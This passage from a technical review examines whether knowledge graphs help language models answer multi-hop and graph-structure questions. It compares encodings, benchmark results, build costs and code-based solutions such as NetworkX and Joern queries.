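Agents may also do better with simple text search than with embeddings. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) gave agents 116 questions about long conversation histories. Searching the text for exact patterns with grep generally led to more accurate answers than embedding-based retrieval. They didn't test a graph, but their results suggest that embedding-based retrieval may be too weak a baseline for judging graph-based retrieval.

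### Questions with three or four steps

A graph should be most useful for questions that require long chains of facts, but graph systems also do worse on these questions. *MEGRAG* (2026) reports that its system took more retrieval steps on longer MuSiQue questions, yet its F1 score fell from 65.4 with two hops to 37.9 with four. A graph can still keep its advantage as scores fall, because ordinary retrieval also gets worse. In *Question-Adaptive Graph Learning for Multi-hop Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), every method did worse as the number of hops grew, but a trained graph retriever increased its lead over the others.

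Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, compared a graph system with ordinary RAG, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. The graph raised F1 from 39.2 to 67.9 on HotpotQA, whose questions take two hops, and from 8.3 to 40.8 on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four. The gain was slightly larger on MuSiQue, but the baseline of 8.3 is suspiciously low, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 26.1 on MuSiQue without retrieval in the tests of HippoRAG 2.

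### The cost of building and updating a graph

Building a graph is slow mainly because a language model has to read the entire collection. On MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare ordinary RAG and 5,560 seconds, about 41 times as long, for Microsoft's GraphRAG. Lagnese and Gaur measured a much smaller ratio on the same dataset with models they ran themselves, 9.0 hours against 23.2. Their ordinary RAG took far longer to prepare than Han and colleagues' did, so the ratio depends heavily on the setup.

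Fan and colleagues measured the cost for each million tokens of text, using GPT-4o mini wherever a method needed a language model:

| Method | Building time | Model cost | Tokens retrieved per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 1.72 hours | $13.19 | 22,160 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1.19 hours | $2.85 | 3,229 |
| LinearRAG | 0.68 hours | $0 | 4,600 |

LinearRAG links entities and passages without extracting relations, so it incurs no model fees. With Search-o1, it still scored well above ordinary retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, although the two methods again searched different material. This also suggests that the connections between passages may matter more than the names of the relations.

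Answering questions can use more language-model tokens than building the graph. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, HippoRAG 2 used 1.2 million tokens to build its graph and 11.3 million to filter triples during retrieval. It used 17.4 million tokens in total, compared with 4.9 million for ordinary RAG, and Han and colleagues found that it raised the overall score from 0.511 to 0.525. On LongBench-v2, a test with very long documents, building the graph used more tokens than any other step, at 184.5 million.

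These figures are for building a graph from scratch, and none of the studies measured what it takes to keep one up to date. In ordinary RAG, a new memo needs only new embeddings. HippoRAG must also extract the memo's triples and compare its names with those already in the graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG may have to regroup some communities and rewrite their summaries. Corrections are harder than additions. If Dina replaces Ana as Ben's manager, the system has to find and remove the old triple and any summary that repeats it. Otherwise the graph will connect Ben to two managers, with nothing to show which one is current.

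## Questions about the shape of a graph

Some questions stay hard even when the graph is complete and up to date. A single triple is enough to answer "Who manages Ben?", but the answer to "How many steps separate Ben from Eve?" depends on how the links fit together. Other questions of this kind include how many links a graph has, who has the most, and whether there is a cycle, a route that returns to its start without repeating a link.

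Shortest-path and multi-hop questions both require several triples, but a multi-hop question such as "Who trained Ben's manager?" includes the relations to follow, while a shortest-path question gives only the two endpoints. To find the shortest path, the model has to find a route and rule out every shorter one, so missing a link anywhere in the graph may change the answer.

### A shortest-path search by hand

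Suppose that six employees have worked together in various pairs. An edge list gives each pair once:

```
(Ana, Ben) (Ana, Dina) (Ben, Carl)
(Ben, Eve) (Dina, Frank) (Eve, Frank)
```

Neighbour lists group the same links by person, so each link appears twice:

```
Ana:   Ben, Dina
Ben:   Ana, Carl, Eve
Carl:  Ben
Dina:  Ana, Frank
Eve:   Ben, Frank
Frank: Dina, Eve
```

To find the distance from Carl to Frank, a program can use breadth-first search, which explores the graph in rounds:

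1. Carl's only neighbour is Ben, so Ben is one step away.
2. Ben's neighbours are Ana, Carl and Eve. The search has already visited Carl, so Ana and Eve are two steps away.
3. Ana leads to Dina, and Eve leads to Frank. Frank is therefore three steps away, and the search stops.

Neighbour lists put each person's links on one line. With the edge list, the model has to check all six pairs for Ben's name, in either position, to find his neighbours. In both cases, it also has to keep track of which people it has visited. If it misses the link between Ben and Eve, it will find the longer route through Ana and Dina and answer "four", which looks just as plausible as "three".

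### "Talk like a Graph"

Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, compared nine ways of writing the same graphs as text. Some used numbered nodes, and others turned the nodes into people and the links into friendships or jointly written papers. The main model was PaLM 62B, an early Google model. The table shows its accuracy with the two layouts above, without examples and with worked examples that included reasoning:

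| Question | Edge list | Neighbour lists | Edge list, with examples | Neighbour lists, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which nodes link to this one? | 19.8% | 53.8% | 22.4% | 30.2% |
| How many links does this node have? | 12.4% | 25.0% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| How many links are there in total? | 14.0% | 10.6% | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| Do these two nodes share a link? | 45.8% | 39.6% | 42.8% | 41.6% |
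| Is there a cycle? | 71.6% | 68.8% | 56.6% | 62.6% |

The neighbour lists and the edge list contained the same links. The neighbour lists were much better for naming a node's neighbours, because the answer is already on one line. The edge list was slightly better for counting all the links, probably because it gives each link only once.

The abstract reports that choosing the right encoding improves accuracy by 4.8% to 61.8%. These figures are the gaps, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the nine encodings, so a typical change of encoding affects accuracy less.

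The scores on yes/no questions are worse than they look. Always answering "no" would have scored 54% on whether two nodes share a link, and always answering "yes" would have scored 82% on whether a graph has a cycle. On a separate set of graphs, PaLM correctly judged whether there was a cycle in 91.7% of graphs where every node links to every other, but in only 5.9% of simple chains, which never have a cycle, so it evidently answered "yes" for almost every graph. PaLM also scored about 0.5% or less when asked which nodes a given node did not link to, which requires comparing that node's links with the full list of nodes.

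### Reasoning models on larger graphs

In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 2,700 graphs with 8 to 160 nodes, taken from real networks of roads, flights, researchers and web pages. They also compared edge lists, neighbour lists, Markdown tables and numbered nodes, and found similar accuracy with all four. Layout seems to affect these models less than it affected PaLM.

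The size of the graph mattered much more. Qwen3-32B solved 87% of the problems with 31 to 50 nodes, but only 47% with 121 to 160. These scores are generous because they count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. When the researchers used the most common of several answers instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the largest graphs depended heavily on the type of task:

- It scored 63% on tasks that require checking every candidate, such as finding the node with the most links.
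- It scored 37% on tasks that require a search, such as counting the nodes within a given number of steps.
- It scored 8% on a group that included minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect every node.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are bad at "intuition", their name for the skill needed for the last group of tasks. A simpler explanation is that these tasks leave more room for mistakes. On a graph with 139 nodes, a minimum spanning tree has 138 links, and choosing one wrong link or making one addition error usually makes the total wrong. The researchers' error analysis fits this. In the last two groups, Qwen3-32B chose a wrong or inefficient method in fewer than 6% of the cases analysed, but made mistakes carrying out the method in 35% and 49%. It also recalled the graph incorrectly in more than 21%.

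To separate text length from graph difficulty, the researchers kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 links but lengthened the nodes' names. As the input grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's score on one task fell from 100% to 22%. They attribute this to weak reasoning over long inputs, but the limit on the models' output may explain part of it. At the longest setting, each name must have taken roughly 130 tokens. A model limited to 32,768 output tokens could write only about 250 such names, and listing all 200 links takes 400, so it would have had to invent abbreviations to work through the whole graph.

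Later models do well on much longer inputs in GraphWalks, a test in which a model must find the nodes a breadth-first search reaches at a given depth. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS &lt;128k* lists GPT-5.2 first with 94.0% on inputs below 128,000 tokens, and the average of 11 models is 66.2%. For longer inputs, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS &gt;128k* lists Claude Mythos Preview first with 80.0%, and the average of seven models is 35.0%.

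The developer site Agentpedia reports Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. The model's F1 score for the search was 91.1 with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. With a million tokens, it scored 97.5 on a simpler GraphWalks task, finding the nodes that point to a given node, so even for this model, following links over several steps was harder than looking them up.

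These scores are consistent with the poor results on graphs with 160 nodes. A search to a fixed depth may involve only a small part of a huge graph, while a minimum spanning tree depends on all of it. F1 also gives credit for partly correct answers. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for another set of graph problems, GPT-4.1 scores 63%, GPT-5 72% and GPT-5.4 84.5%, so OpenAI's models have improved there too, though by less.

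### HopQA and the form of the answer

Some systems use a graph neural network, which combines information from linked nodes, to convert the graph into lists of numbers. The language model receives these "graph tokens" alongside the tokens of the question, either in place of a text description of the graph or in addition to one. In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, can use such input.

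In the HopQA test, a model must find the shortest distance between two nodes in a graph. The answer is always a whole number from 1 to 5, and each number is correct equally often, so guessing scores 20%. There are 1,000 test questions for each of four graphs: DBLP (research publications), a biomedical graph, GoodReads (books) and PubMed (citations between medical papers).

The researchers tested two existing systems, G-Retriever and LLaGA, and their own system, S²GE. The strict score requires the response to contain only a single valid number. The parsed score uses the first number that can be extracted from the response.

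| Graph | G-Retriever, strict | G-Retriever, parsed | LLaGA, strict | LLaGA, parsed | S²GE, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBLP | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.3% | 12.6% | 36.5% |
| Biomedical | 0.0% | 45.8% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 57.8% |
| GoodReads | 0.0% | 41.3% | 6.8% | 16.8% | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 0.0% | 20.3% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 52.0% |

G-Retriever's zero scores are partly due to badly formatted answers, such as "3434" or "111", whose first digit was sometimes right. With parsing, it scored well above chance on two graphs but only about at chance on DBLP and PubMed. S²GE's average lead over the better existing system falls from 53.5 points with strict scoring to about 23 with parsing.

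Training probably accounts for some of the remaining lead. S²GE was trained on 2,000 HopQA questions for each graph, which also taught it the required form. The other two systems were the published versions, without this training.

### Readable, shuffled and missing graphs

Guo and colleagues then changed S²GE's graph tokens. In one condition they shuffled the tokens, and in another they removed them. These are the strict scores from one training run:

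| Graph | Readable | Shuffled | No graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBLP | 34.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Biomedical | 57.8% | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| GoodReads | 76.6% | 34.2% | 9.8% |
| PubMed | 52.0% | 51.3% | 19.5% |

The shuffled version keeps the content of the tokens, so comparing it with the readable one shows the effect of order. Order mattered greatly on DBLP and GoodReads but hardly on PubMed. On the biomedical graph, S²GE did about as well with no graph, so a high score there is no evidence that a system used the links. This also weakens the case that G-Retriever's 45.8% came from the graph. The questions may contain clues to the answers, for example if certain kinds of entity are usually a certain distance apart.

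Some scores are below the 20% that a model would get by giving the same valid number every time. Shuffling or removing the graph may therefore have disrupted the form of the answers as well as their content. One failure the researchers tracked on DBLP was a long run of digits, mostly 8s.

S²GE's success also doesn't show that Llama learned to search a graph. Before Llama receives any input, the system selects up to 32 nodes around the two endpoints, measures their distances within this sample, and uses those distances to order them. If the sample contains a shortest path, an ordinary program has already done the search that the question requires. Removing the distance cues and the number of links each node has lowered the PubMed score from 52.0% to 45.9%. Removing the question-based selection of nodes lowered it to 25.0%, so getting the relevant part of the graph into the input mattered more.

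### When the text already gives the answer

Links can also be unnecessary. In node classification, a model predicts a node's category, such as the topic of a research paper in a citation network. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (Xu, You and Ma, 2025) compared three inputs for this task, using Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model. The first was LLaGA's structural template, which arranges a node's neighbourhood as a tree and adds numbers describing each node's position. The second replaced the tree with a random selection of neighbours, and the third contained only the node's own text.

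| Graph | Structural template | Random neighbours | Central node only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora (research papers) | 88.1% | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| Citeseer (research papers) | 80.3% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| PubMed (research papers) | 92.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| School (web pages) | 66.4% | 82.0% | 91.1% |
| Roman Empire (Wikipedia) | 48.6% | 59.7% | 62.2% |
| Amazon Ratings (products) | 41.0% | 41.7% | 40.4% |
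| Average | 69.5% | 74.5% | 75.3% |

The central node's text alone had the best average, but only because of two graphs, School and Roman Empire. Without them, the template averages 75.5% and the central node's text 74.6%. Linked nodes in School and Roman Empire usually belong to different categories, so a neighbour's text can easily mislead the model. Neighbours did help on the citation graphs Cora and Citeseer, where papers mostly cite others on the same topic.

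A paper called "Training Neural Networks with Less Data" is clearly about machine learning. The fact that it cites other papers on neural networks points to the same category. In terms of probability, the links are redundant when

$$P(\text{category} \mid \text{text}, \text{links}) = P(\text{category} \mid \text{text})$$

Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may treat a graph mainly as an unordered set of texts. They cite Guan and colleagues (2025), who found that models' attention didn't follow the links in a graph. Their finding fits the suggestion, but attention is weak evidence of what information a model uses, as the experiments in *Format as a Prior* showed.

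None of this establishes how well models handle questions about paths. If Ben and Eve had never worked together, the six names in the example would be the same, but the distance from Carl to Frank would be four instead of three. A model needs the links to determine which distance is correct. The study did include one task about links, predicting whether two nodes share one. Random neighbours scored higher on average than the structural template, 83.9% compared with 81.8%. But the graph determined which nodes counted as neighbours, so even this simpler input used its links.

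### Letting a program do the search

A model doesn't have to trace a path itself. It can write a short program that uses an existing graph algorithm, much as it can write a database query to find a fact. In Python, with a library called NetworkX, the question about Carl and Frank takes a few lines:

```
import networkx as nx

g = nx.Graph([("Ana", "Ben"), ("Ana", "Dina"),
              ("Ben", "Carl"), ("Ben", "Eve"),
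              ("Dina", "Frank"), ("Eve", "Frank")])
print(nx.shortest_path_length(g, "Carl", "Frank"))
```

The program prints 3. The model still has to recognise the question as a shortest-path problem and copy the links correctly, but the library keeps track of the visited nodes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three of their tasks. For the largest graphs, accuracy by majority vote was:

| Task | Qwen3-32B | With code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With code | GPT-5 mini | With code |
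| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heaviest triangle of linked nodes | 42.2% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 99.0% |
| Nodes within *k* steps | 10.0% | 96.7% | 33.3% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% | 100% |

Writing code raised the models' scores by 67 to 100 points on the last two tasks, while changing the layout of the graph made little difference in the same study. The models evidently understood the problems well enough to program a solution but couldn't reliably carry out all the steps in text.

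All three tasks have well-known solutions, which makes them easy to program. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) describes a harder set of 239 graph problems from programming competitions. Many of these require a modified version of a standard algorithm, or a new algorithm, so a model can't solve them just by calling a library function.

Programs suit JSON data for the same reason. In *Better Think with Tables*, models added up values from football records correctly only about 15% of the time, whether the records were prose or a table. If the same records were in JSON, one line of Python could add up the goals of every Argentinian player:

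```
sum(p["goals"] for p in players if p["nationality"] == "Argentina")
```

This line works only if every record uses the same field names and spells the nationality the same way. Explicit structure helps here because it lets a program find the right values, even if it doesn't affect how well the model reads them.

JSON can also carry a model's request to a program. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this with Joern, a tool that represents software as a graph. Typical questions ask how a user's input could reach a database call, which means finding a path. In one design, the model wrote queries in Joern's own language. In another, it filled in a JSON object with fields such as "source" and "sink", and ordinary code turned this into a query. In a third, the model worked as an agent that called several search tools. The table shows how often each design gave the right result on 20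 tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Model | Direct query | JSON request | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

The JSON design had an advantage in the test because Narasimhan's conversion code covered every task. A question outside its fixed set of query types would need new code. The agent's scores may be too low because the scoring compared its written answer with Joern's raw output.

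Valid queries often returned wrong results. All of Llama 3.3 70B's direct queries ran without error, but only 30% gave the right result. With the JSON design, both large models always produced valid requests, but more than 40% of the results were wrong. The model still has to work out what the user means, for example that "database query" refers to a function called "execute" in the program being searched.

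The smaller models often failed earlier, with only 53% to 65% of their JSON requests leading to a query that ran. Of the queries that ran, 54% to 66% gave the right result, about the same as for the large models. These may have come from the easier tasks, but the similar rates suggest that the small models' main difficulty was filling in the schema.
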